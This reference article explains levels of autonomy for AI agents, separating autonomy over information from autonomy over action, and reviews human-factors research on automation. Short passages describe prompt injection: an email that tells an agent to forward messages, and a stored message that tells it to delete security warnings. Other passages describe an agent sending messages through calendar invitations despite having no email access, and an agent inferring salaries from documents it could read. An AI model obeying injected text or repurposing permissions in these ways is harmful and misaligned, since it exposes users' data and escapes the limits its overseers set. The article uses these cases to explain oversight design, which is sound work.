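# Levels of autonomy for AI agents: autonomy over information and autonomy over action

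## What is the difference between autonomy over information and autonomy over action?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal using other software, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a payment service. An agent's autonomy is how far it may go before a person has to decide or approve something, and whoever deploys the agent has to set that limit. Writers on agents often measure autonomy on a single scale, from a chatbot that only answers questions to a system that works without supervision.

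Some ordinary agents are hard to rank on a single scale of autonomy. One agent may be free to search and read anything, while a person must approve every change it tries to make. Another may see only the inputs someone gives it but act on them unsupervised. The first has more autonomy over information, and the second has more autonomy over action.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "agent", even among leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as language models that direct their own processes and tool use. Neither definition distinguishes between looking up information and taking actions that change something.

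### How an agent runs

Most current agents use large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, and run in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, divides the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome. For distinguishing autonomy over information from autonomy over action, four steps are more useful: the agent gathers information, interprets it, decides what to do and acts. The results of the action become new information for the next round.

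Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that a user asks to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, categorises the expense and submits it through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent does not know what the cap is, so it may ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again. Here the agent is asking for permission to read something, which shows that approval can apply to gathering information as well as to acting, although most discussion of oversight concerns acting.

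The model cannot file an expense by itself because it only produces output. The software around it, known as the harness, carries out the remaining steps. In a submission to the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic (2026) describes the harness as the wrapper that manages prompts, formats tool calls, carries context from one turn to the next and keeps the loop running until the task is done. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes the harness from the environment (the files, browsers and databases in which the agent works) and from the commercial platform that delivers the agent to users.

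A tool call is a single request from the model to run a tool. The model names the tool and supplies the details, the harness passes the request on or refuses it, and the result comes back to the model as new input. The harness can also hold a request until a person approves it, which makes that point in the loop an approval gate.

Reading a message and deleting it are both tool calls with a name and some arguments, and nothing in the mechanism marks reading as harmless. The people who build the tools and configure the harness have to make that distinction.

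### Capability, permission and autonomy

Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist writing for the training company SANS in August 2026, describes an agent that removes phishing messages (fraudulent emails that try to trick people into giving up passwords or money) from staff mailboxes. We will use this example throughout. Suppose the agent can respond to a suspect message in three ways. It can quarantine the message, which an administrator can later restore. It can delete the message, perhaps permanently. Or it can send the user a notification, which nobody can take back.

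Capability is what the agent is technically able to do. For example, the model may well be able to write a script that empties a mail server. Permission is what the agent is allowed to do, and its account might cover only single messages in staff mailboxes. Autonomy depends on whether someone has to approve each deletion before it happens. Two organisations could run the same model with the same account and differ only in whether they require that approval.

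Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, build their framework on this separation. They describe five versions of one research agent with the same model, tools, computer and user request. The versions differ only in the user's role, which ranges from operator at the lowest level of autonomy to observer at the highest. An agent that scores well on benchmarks still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has considerable autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

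In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) likewise holds that an agent's configuration, rather than its list of available tools, determines its autonomy. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri ask for the user's input at most steps, whereas a user can set Claude Code, a programming agent, to complete many steps from one prompt.

People grant permissions with a purpose in mind, but an agent may find other uses for them. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent that cannot use email sends someone a message by writing it in the description of a calendar invitation. No component malfunctions, and the agent has permission to edit the calendar, but nobody meant to let it send messages.

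These distinctions still do not separate information from action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats autonomy and agency as two independent axes of five levels each, and defines agency as what a system can "perceive and affect". The paper notes that access to information limits an agent in practice as much as the scope of its actions does, but puts both on the agency axis. To distinguish the two kinds of autonomy, one has to split that axis into perceiving and affecting, and ask how much of each the agent may do without approval.

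### The two kinds of autonomy

An AI agent has autonomy over information when it can choose what to look at, gather it and interpret it without a person's approval. It has autonomy over action when it can choose and make changes to the world without a person's approval, including changes to files, accounts and mailboxes as well as physical things.

Not everyone would count freedom over information as autonomy. Amazon Web Services' *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* uses the label "No Agency" for systems that cannot make changes on their own. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, objects that a read-only agent still formulates its own queries, picks its sources and judges what is relevant, and can expose confidential data while doing so. Huang has the better argument, because an agent that chooses which of ten thousand mailboxes to examine is exercising discretion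 that someone could sensibly want to limit.

The common operations sort as follows.

| Operation | Side | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Information | The agent chooses what to look for |
| Reading | Information | The content normally stays as it was |
| Summarising | Information | The agent interprets what it has gathered |
| Recommending | Contested | The agent selects a change, and a person makes it |
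| Drafting | Information, while the draft stays with the user | Saving it over a shared file would be an action |
| Sending | Action | The message reaches someone else |
| Deleting | Action | The content is gone, sometimes for good |

This sorting broadly follows NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which came out of a workshop with about 140 experts and groups agent tools into perception, reasoning and action. Some of its classifications are less obvious than the ones above. For example, it classifies logging in to a service as action, though an agent often logs in only to read.

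Stein used a language model to sort 177,436 publicly available agent tools into the three groups. Fourteen human validators checked a hundred tools each and agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time, so the groups are usable, though the line between them isn't sharp. Weighted by downloads, action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads count installations, not how often agents call a tool. The figures also reflect which tools agents can reach, not how freely they can use them, since an action tool that requires approval counts the same as one that doesn't.

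Recommendations are hard to classify because autonomy over action has two parts, choosing a change and carrying it out, and an agent that recommends a change does some of the choosing but leaves a person to carry it out. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published a six-level scale that groups recommendations with information and analysis at Level 0 because humans perform all the actions. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has classified them differently. The ten-level scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, as VentureBeat reproduces it, covers "decision and action selection" and includes narrowing the options as part of that selection. At its third level, the computer "narrows the selection down to a few" for a human to choose from.

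The phishing agent shows why the disagreement matters. Suppose it reviews 4,000 messages and recommends that an administrator delete 40. The administrator can reject all 40 recommendations, so the agent has deleted nothing by itself. But probably no one will check the other 3,960 messages, and the agent alone decided to leave them out. From here on, an agent that only recommends counts as low on action autonomy, because nothing changes until a person acts. This convention understates the agent's influence when people tend to accept its recommendations.

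### Four versions of the phishing agent

With the two kinds of autonomy on separate axes, the same job allows four arrangements.

| | Low autonomy over action | High autonomy over action |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy over information** | The agent examines only the messages that staff report. A person approves every quarantine, deletion and notification. | A fixed filter deletes any message that matches a set pattern. Nobody approves the deletions. |
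| **High autonomy over information** | The agent searches all mailboxes and decides which senders and links to look into. A person approves every quarantine, deletion and notification. | The agent searches and investigates in the same way, then quarantines, deletes and notifies on its own. |

In one arrangement that Zeltser describes for SANS, an agent can read freely but needs approval for each deletion. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in energy operations, where an assistant writes and runs its own database queries, calls calculation routines and assembles the findings, while a human makes the decision. Autonomy over information can be "high" on the grid and still have limits, as it does here, because a set workflow routes each question to one specialist component.

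Huang's example is a fraud-detection agent that goes through millions of transactions a day and starts its own investigations, but cannot block a payment or change an account. It flags suspicious cases for people to review.

The fixed filter is a real example of low autonomy over information combined with high autonomy over action, and it needs no advanced technology. It checks one message at a time for a pattern that a person chose in advance and follows no leads. It destroys matching messages without asking, which may be the most drastic action on the grid.

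The filter in this example is not an AI agent in the sense used here, because no model chooses its steps, and the person who wrote the rule arguably chose the action as well. A language model would qualify if it received one reported message at a time, with no search tool and no access to any other mailbox, and chose between quarantine, deletion and notification without approval. It would choose and carry out its own actions on inputs that somebody else selected. Huang has a comparable category, "write-only" agents that operate on predefined inputs, though his own example, an agent that manages server configurations, still reads configuration files and performance metrics. An agent with no information at all would have nothing to act on, so this corner can only mean little freedom over information rather than none.

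Agents can also sit between the corners. Zeltser points out in the SANS article that an organisation can send what the phishing agent removes to a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting it permanently, and then let the agent handle routine removals without approval. The agent gains autonomy over one action while another still needs approval, and its freedom to read is unchanged.

### Three senses of independence

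The grid suggests that the two kinds of autonomy are independent. That could mean three different things, for which this reference uses its own names: separate settings, separate effects and separate risks.

With separate settings, a person can change one kind of autonomy without changing the other. Current products offer this at least in part. For example, users of Anthropic's Claude apps can mark each action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so they can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

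Separate effects means that gathering information changes nothing, but reading can still cause harm. Anthropic describes an agent that has no access to the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The agent has permission to read all of these documents and changes none of them, but the result is still a serious breach of privacy.

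The risks of the two kinds of autonomy are separate if the danger of one doesn't depend on the level of the other. Prompt injection is the obvious problem with treating them as separate. An attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. For example, an email in the user's inbox might contain an instruction to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. Stein notes that an agent is more likely to encounter such instructions when it reads the open web, and can act on them only if it has the tools to do so. The phishing agent is especially exposed because its job is to read messages from attackers.

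An administrator can set an agent's permissions to read and to act independently, even when their effects overlap. Suppose an agent that investigates suspected phishing can read freely but needs approval for everything else, and it opens a link in a suspicious message to inspect the page. The harness treats this as reading, but the visit may reveal to the sender that the address is in use, or trigger whatever the link was built to trigger. Permission to read therefore allows some changes without approval.

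Suppose the agent reads only stored copies of messages, so reading them changes nothing. One copy contains an instruction to delete every warning from the security team. If the agent is allowed to delete without approval, the instruction can lead it to delete those warnings, even though the settings for reading and deleting are separate. If deletion requires approval, the instruction leads at most to a strange request that an administrator can reject.

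The failure can also lie in the settings alone. A mail product with a single switch for "mailbox access" would let an agent both read and delete messages, even though the agent could read them without changing any. Product designers could split the switch in two, but that would not address links that trigger an action when visited or instructions hidden in a message.

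## How did information and action come to be rated on separate scales?

Engineers were grading how much a machine does for its operator long before AI agents existed. The best-known early scale, from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), covered decisions and actions but not the gathering of information. Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. An operator on a ship can move such an arm directly, or can assign it a short task, such as unscrewing a nut, and leave a computer to carry out the movements. The scale has ten levels, starting with the computer giving no help and rising to the computer deciding and acting without any say from the human.

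### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Sheridan restated the levels in a 1992 book. The table condenses that version, which *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003) reproduces in full.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the human does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the set down to a few |
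| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the computer decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

The ten-level scale that VentureBeat credits to Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens is a later printing of this list.

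Proud and colleagues point out that levels 2 to 4 concern who makes the decision, while levels 5 to 9 concern how the computer carries it out. Levels 1 and 10 are the limits of both. They suggest that "Sheridan's Levels of Autonomous Decision-Making and Execution" would be a more accurate name for the list.

None of the levels depends on how the computer gets its information. If the phishing agent deletes a message only after an administrator approves, it is at level 5 whether it examines one message that an employee reported or searches every mailbox in the company. That difference would matter a great deal to an administrator worried about privacy.

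### Four stages, each with its own level

Twenty-two years after the undersea report, Sheridan co-wrote the paper that filled this gap, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages. Information acquisition covers sensing, monitoring and bringing things to a person's attention. Information analysis covers processing that information and predicting what will happen next. Decision and action selection is choosing what to do, and action implementation is doing it. An AI agent's loop of gathering, interpreting, deciding and acting follows the same division.

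Each of the four stages has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system can have a different level at each stage. A weather service might collect and analyse its measurements automatically while a forecaster decides whether to issue a warning. Separate levels make it possible to describe that service without calling it "half automated".

A recommendation belongs to the decision selection stage. An agent that recommends deletions and waits for approval therefore rates fairly high on decision selection and low on action implementation.

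Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to use the model to choose which functions to automate, and how far. Their main test is what a given level does to the people who work with the machine, because automation changes a person's job as well as taking over part of it. In a review from the same year, *Designing automation for human use*, Parasuraman listed four effects to look for:

- Mental workload is how much the job demands of the person's attention. An administrator who has to approve hundreds of deletions a day may have more work than before.
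- Situation awareness is the person's grasp of what is going on. If the agent handles every phishing message, the administrator may not notice that someone is targeting the payroll department.
- Complacency is a failure to check the machine because it is usually right.
- Skill degradation is the loss of abilities that the person no longer practises, such as recognising a forged sender.

A design that does well on these primary criteria is then judged on secondary ones, including how reliable the automation is, how much harm a wrong decision or action would do, and how easily the system integrates with other systems. For the phishing agent, permanently deleting a legitimate email would do more harm than quarantining it.

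For air traffic control, the 2000 paper's criteria allow high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information if the system proves reliable, but for choosing an action only where the risk is low. When a wrong choice could be dangerous, as when two aircraft are on converging paths, the computer should do no more than suggest one option to the controller, which is level 4 on the older scale. If designers automate risky decisions anyway, they should leave a person some part in carrying them out.

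This is an early argument for giving a machine more freedom over information than over action, based on the consequences of mistakes. It assumes that the main risk with automated information is unreliability. But the messages the phishing agent reads might contain instructions from an attacker, which radar returns normally don't, so the recommendation doesn't automatically apply to agents that read text from strangers.

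The separation soon reached engineering standards. FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US aviation regulator's human-factors design standard, has separate sections for information automation, decision aids and control automation, but keeps a single list of levels, from high to low. The chapter warns that when a machine takes over some of their tasks, users may process less information, or process it less deeply, and understand the overall situation less well. Automating only the information tasks can therefore still weaken a person's decisions.

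### NASA's scale for spacecraft

The 2000 model treats each stage as a continuum, and Proud, Hart and Mrozinski wrote out the steps along each one. They were part of a team developing a prototype flight-management system for a planned crewed spacecraft, and they repeatedly faced the question of how autonomous it should be. They found no standard way to answer this during design, and they thought much of the literature assumed that every system should aim for complete autonomy.

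The team had already sorted its software functions into monitoring, analysing, deciding and acting when it noticed that these matched the four stages. It took the names from John Boyd's "OODA loop", a military model of how people make decisions, whose steps are observe, orient (make sense of what one has observed), decide and act. The team liked Boyd's version partly because it includes feedback, so a decision can lead to a new analysis or a request for another observation instead of an action.

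Each of the four functions has a scale of eight levels, from complete human responsibility at level 1 to complete computer responsibility at level 8. At levels 1 and 2, the human does most of the work. At levels 3 to 5, the computer works with human involvement. From level 6 up, the computer works independently, and the human sees less and can override less. The wording of the levels changes from one function to the next.

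| Function | Level 3: the computer... | Level 5: the computer... | Level 8: the computer... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Gathers information and displays all of it | Displays "non-prioritized, filtered information" | Gathers, filters and prioritises data but displays none |
| Orient | Supplies most of the analysis, which the human interprets | Interprets the data, with the human as backup | Produces a result that the human never sees |
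| Decide | Ranks the options too, but the human's ranking comes first | Ranks the options and displays all results, with reasons | Makes the final ranking and does not display it |
| Act | "executes decision after human approval" | Allows a limited time for a veto, then executes | Executes and "does not allow any human interaction" |

The same level number means different things for different functions. At level 4 for observing, the computer displays all the information and highlights what seems relevant, while at level 5 it begins to withhold some. At level 5 for acting, the computer acts unless somebody stops it in time. Proud and colleagues tried to make the steps between levels similar in size, but they caution that a 5 for acting does not involve the same costs or training as a 5 for orienting.

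The two information scales measure how much of the work the computer does and how much the person gets to see, which is not quite the same as autonomy over information. The fixed mail filter would score high for observing because no human gathers or sorts anything, yet it chooses nothing for itself. The difference mattered less in 2003, when programmers mostly decided where software looked for information. Assessing an AI agent requires asking both how much of the searching it does and who decides where it searches.

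To choose a level, the NASA team wrote a questionnaire for designers, programmers and operators. The version for "decide" functions has 35 questions, including how likely an unforeseen situation is and how much time there would be to respond. It produces the highest level that people would trust and the level that gives the best return for its cost, and the design follows the lower of the two. If automating a function to level 6 would be worth the money but operators would trust it only to level 4, the designers either stop at 4 or try to earn more trust through testing and training.

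In a trial on NASA's planned Orbital Space Plane, functions for the ascent tended to score higher on autonomy than those for other phases of flight, which makes sense because there is little time to react. "Decide" functions tended to score lowest in every phase, which the team attributes to NASA's long practice of having humans make most decisions. The scores thus reflect what experienced engineers would accept, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of what works best. The team had not yet calibrated the questionnaire, so its scores could rank functions against each other but could not reliably assign a function to a specific level, such as level 5.

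NASA extended the approach for a later vehicle by creating the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool. *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* describes the tool as a way to identify the right levels for a crewed spacecraft.

### The phishing agent as a profile

A single number would not show how two versions of the phishing agent differ. The first reads freely but needs approval to act. The second sees only the messages that staff forward to it, but can quarantine them without approval. The levels below illustrate the difference by applying NASA's wording to both versions.

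| Function | Agent that searches all mailboxes | Agent confined to reported messages |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | 6: it gathers messages and lists the suspicious ones by priority | 1: staff find and supply every message |
| Orient | 6: it interprets the evidence and displays its findings | 6: it interprets the evidence and displays its findings |
| Decide | 5: it ranks the possible responses and gives all its reasons | 7: it displays its preferred response without reasons |
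| Act | 3: it removes a message after approval | 6: it quarantines the message and informs an administrator, who can restore it |

Each column adds up to 20, so both agents have an average level of 5, but they need very different safeguards. The first needs limits on which mailboxes it may open and what it may keep from them. The second needs a good way to restore messages and someone to check the quarantine. Averaging the levels is also doubtful because nothing shows that one step in observing equals one step in acting.

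Sheridan and Verplank's scale puts the first agent at level 5, because it waits for approval, and the second at level 7, because it acts and then reports. But someone who saw only those numbers would conclude that the second agent had more autonomy overall, and wouldn't know that the first could read the whole company's mail.

The profile is also incomplete, because it doesn't show how much an agent can access. The first agent would be rated 6 for observing whether it searched ten mailboxes or ten thousand, since levels record how the human and the machine divide a function. A description of an agent therefore also needs to state its permissions.

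### The case against levels

Sheridan himself came to have doubts about the levels. In 2000 he observed that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected" (quoted in Shneiderman, 2020, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*). Shneiderman, a computer scientist, calls the one-dimensional list "mind-limiting" and finds the same thinking in the car industry's six levels for self-driving vehicles. He also cites the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense and in 2012 judged levels of autonomy "unproductive" as the scientific basis for a development plan.

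Shneiderman's main objection to a single scale from human control to automation is that more of one has to mean less of the other, so he puts them on separate axes. A surgical robot is highly automated, yet it gives the surgeon finer control over an incision than bare hands would. An airbag is also highly automated but leaves no time for human control. Playing the piano takes a lot of human control and little automation. To warn against too much automation, he uses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers relied on one sensor for a system that could push the nose down. They left the system out of the manual, and the pilots were not trained to override it.

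He makes the same criticism of the four stages, arguing that they refine the levels but still treat full automation as the goal. That is unfair to the model of 2000, which was meant for deciding what to automate and to what extent, and which came with advice against high levels of automation for risky decisions. Proud and colleagues also report that complete autonomy is often impractical.

His main point is sound, but it concerns automation, and autonomy is a narrower idea. Giving an agent more autonomy removes some human decisions by definition, but it need not remove all human control. The second phishing agent quarantines messages without asking, but the administrator can still watch the quarantine, restore a message or switch the agent off. The NASA scale partly captures this, since a human can still override the computer afterwards at levels 6 and 7 for acting.

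In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that levels of autonomy are "incomplete and insufficient" for designing human-machine teams because they leave out how team members depend on each other. In their alternative, coactive design, people and machines work in parallel, and each may need the other's help to understand a problem or carry out a task. Suppose an agent proposes deleting a message, and an administrator refuses because the sender is a genuine new supplier. A good agent would use that fact to reconsider twenty similar messages. The administrator has then contributed to the analysis, although the profile assigns that stage to the agent. A profile shows who normally does the work at each stage, but not what the person and the agent need to tell each other.

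Two years later the same group published *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013). According to Shneiderman, they argued that mistaken ideas about autonomy do damage partly because they lead to further misconceptions.

Real work also does not pass neatly through four stages. When the phishing agent opens a link to see where it leads, it decides and acts in order to observe something. Boyd's feedback loops, which Proud and colleagues adopted, already allow for this. Researchers can use the stages to classify functions without fixing their order, and an agent may move among them many times in a minute. This resolves the objection about sequence, but not the question of how to classify a single step that belongs to two stages at once.

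Other critics doubt that levels help designers at all. Kaber, an engineer who studies automation, opened a journal's special issue on levels of automation with a list of complaints. Two of them, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, are that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. Both complaints apply to the phishing agent. Its profile shows that an administrator approves deletions, but not whether the administrator, the employer or the software company should answer for a lost contract. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies in which people ran complex industrial processes. They report that human-factors models did little to predict how well those people performed.

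In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the model he helped create. He argues that simplifying some parts of it and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. His defence relies on the "degree of automation", a ranking that combines stage and level so that later stages and higher levels count as more. The ranking is used to predict how people perform alongside automation, and a disputed 2014 meta-analysis supports this use. It can help predict whether a supervisor will cope, but it is again a single scale, so an administrator setting the phishing agent's permissions would still have to look at each stage separately.

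Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, also keeps levels, but has designers choose them for each function and lets a task's level change as needs change. For example, during a wave of phishing attacks, an administrator could let the agent quarantine messages without approval for a day and leave its access to mailboxes unchanged.

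## Does a human supervisor do worse when action is automated than when information is?

Laboratory experiments suggest that people cope worse with a machine's failure when the machine chooses or carries out actions for them than when it only gives them information. Most of those experiments used students, though, and the few with professionals don't show a consistent pattern.

An automated system can stop working or keep running but make mistakes. If the phishing agent stops during an attack, an administrator has to go through the mailboxes by hand. If it flags a real invoice as dangerous, the administrator has to notice the error. Researchers have tested both kinds of failure, with different results.

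### The lumberjack effect

The "lumberjack effect" is human-factors researchers' name for the idea that automation helps while it works, but more automation does more harm when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), based mainly on their 2014 meta-analysis.

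The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with fully manual work at the bottom.

They then ranked the same conditions by how well people did. The original papers rarely reported the size of their effects, so the analysts used only the order, and they treated two conditions as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 (exactly opposite orders) to +1 (the same order).

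Suppose an experiment compares three versions of the phishing agent. One only diagnoses suspicious messages, another also recommends a response, and the most automated one also carries out the response once the administrator approves it. Each of the three possible pairs of versions counts as an agreement if the more automated version gives the better result, and as a disagreement if it gives the worse one. Without ties, tau is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs.

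- If results improve with each step up in automation, all three pairs agree and tau is +1.
- If the version that recommends does worst and the version that acts does best, two pairs agree and one disagrees. Tau is (2 − 1)/3, or +.33.
- If the versions that diagnose and recommend tie, and the version that acts does worse than both, two pairs disagree and one is tied. The usual correction for ties divides by √(3 × 2) instead of 3, which gives −.82.

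Tau does not measure how large a difference is. A delay of two seconds and a wiped mail server would count equally if both differences were significant.

The analysts calculated tau for each experiment and averaged the results.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −.34 |
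| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 |

People with more automation tended to do better in routine conditions and worse after a breakdown. The result for situation awareness was only just statistically significant, and the drop in workload was not quite significant. Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell as automation increased, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

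The analysts then looked for a point where the trade-off became steeper. Six of the experiments compared automation that only supported information analysis with automation that also helped select an action. In those six, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown.

Their explanation is that choosing an action keeps a person aware of the situation. An administrator who decides what to do about each phishing message has to think about who is sending them and whom they target. Someone who receives a list of recommended deletions can work through it without thinking about either, and is then less prepared if the agent stops working. The analysts recommend that people stay involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may need to take over. But they found no degree of automation low enough to bring benefits without any drawbacks.

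### The evidence behind the steepest drop

The figure of −.90 is not decisive, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with values of −.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The analysts looked for this boundary after seeing the overall results, so the pattern is more likely to be due to chance than if they had predicted it and tested it on new data.

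The value of −.82 comes from an experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). The researchers trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, the student had to identify it, order the right repair and keep the capsule's oxygen within limits until the repair was finished.

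There were four groups of 14 students. The first had no aid. The second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, the third had one that also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth had one that carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. Everyone worked by hand for 40 minutes, then for three 40-minute blocks with their group's aid, if any, and then by hand again.

All three aids helped as long as they worked. Students with an aid identified nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for students without one. Students whose aid carried out the actions were also the fastest, taking about 21 seconds to identify a fault, compared with 28 for students using the other two.

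In the last block, students who had used the aids that diagnosed or recommended were better at controlling the oxygen by hand than they had been at the start. Students whose aid had carried out the actions were slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak, although the difference was statistically significant. None of the groups became worse at diagnosing faults.

This is the same pattern as in the tied example above. The drop came between recommending an action and carrying it out, whereas the meta-analysis places the critical step earlier, between analysing information and recommending an action. For taking over by hand, the only evidence for that earlier step is the one remaining experiment.

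Lack of practice is also a simpler explanation for the result than lost awareness. The students became worse only at the task the aid had been doing for them. Similarly, an administrator who lets the phishing agent quarantine messages might forget how to do it by hand but still know which attacks are under way.

An earlier study with a version of the same simulation found the opposite. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, people whose aid acted unless they vetoed it took over better after a failure than people whose aid only made recommendations. The veto group had apparently spent more time checking. But the veto gave them a fixed period for checking, and the groups also differed in time pressure, so the study doesn't show whether the greater automation helped.

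### Why the experiments cannot produce a single score

In the meta-analysis, one condition counted as more automated than another only if it was at least as automated at every stage and more automated at one or more of them. This rule could not rank a high level at an early stage against a low level at a late one. That would require a common unit for levels and stages, which the analysts doubt anyone can create. None of the 18 experiments made such a comparison, so the analysts did not have to solve the problem.

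The two phishing agents rated on NASA's scale are such a pair. Both score 20 if every stage counts equally. If observing counts double, the agent that searches all mailboxes scores higher, 26 to 21. If acting counts double instead, the agent confined to reported messages scores higher, 26 to 23.

Anyone who gives an AI agent a single autonomy score has therefore decided how heavily to weight searching against acting, even if they don't say so. Someone worried about privacy would give more weight to searching, and someone worried about lost messages would give more to acting. The experiments don't show that either is wrong. They also don't show whether an administrator would supervise one of these two agents better than the other, because none of them tested trading one kind of autonomy for the other.

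Airlines ran into a similar problem. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 2013 report by a US aviation working group on how crews manage a plane's flight path. Several airlines' policies had defined levels of automation as a simple ladder. The airlines concluded from experience that no such ladder existed, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations. They changed their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation.

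### Does the effect hold for professionals?

Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and Jamieson and Skraaning list those four separately. The values for routine performance were −.82 and 0 for two groups of military personnel, 0 for air traffic controllers and +1 for airline pilots. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured how people took over after a breakdown, and its value for that was 0.

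Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the meta-analysis may support predictions about simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but not about complex work. They are right to question how far the result generalises. But the four experiments gave conflicting results and only one tested a breakdown, so they can't show that professionals are immune to the effect.

Their list also included results from their own experiment, which they later published in full as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, with a computer system that supported the procedures to different degrees. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload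 and on performance during failures did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection was that a valve in the plant had failed to close, while the system helping the crew kept working. Similarly, if the company's mail server crashed and the phishing agent helped to restore it, a more capable agent would probably be an advantage, but that would not show how the administrator would cope if the agent itself failed.

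They also criticised the measure of situation awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Their other objections were that:

- the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures;
- eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference in how they handled failures;
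- the crews' own ratings of how far automation left them out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings little weight.

The point about ratings is the weakest of these, because people can feel left out and still perform well. The objection about the valve is much stronger, because the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation fails.

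Wickens and colleagues accept that the lack of real operators in complex settings was an "obvious drawback" of their meta-analysis, and they call the question open. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They have good reason to doubt that the effect applies to professionals in general, but an experiment in which the automation kept working can't rule that out.

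### A different line in air traffic control

In the NASA study *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) made the main distinction between thinking and both perceiving and moving, rather than between information and action. They tested adaptive automation, which switches on when a person seems overloaded and off when the person recovers.

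Forty students cleared aircraft for landing on a simulated radar screen while monitoring a separate gauge. When a student's performance on the gauge fell well below their training level, an experimenter switched on automation for the aircraft task without telling the student. Four groups each received help with a different one of the four stages, from acquiring information to implementing actions, and a fifth group worked entirely by hand.

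Students seemed to do best at clearing aircraft when the automation helped them carry out actions, although the difference between stages was only marginally significant. They watched the gauge better when the computer moved the radar view or issued clearances than when it displayed an analysis of the traffic. Kaber and colleagues concluded that people adapt better to automation that gathers information or carries out actions than to automation that analyzes information or makes decisions.

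This conclusion is weaker because the screen showed five aircraft at a time to the groups that had help with gathering information or implementing actions, but six to the groups that had help with analysis or decisions. The researchers made this adjustment after pilot tests to keep workload similar across the groups, but it divided the groups in the same way as the results did. Each group also had only eight students.

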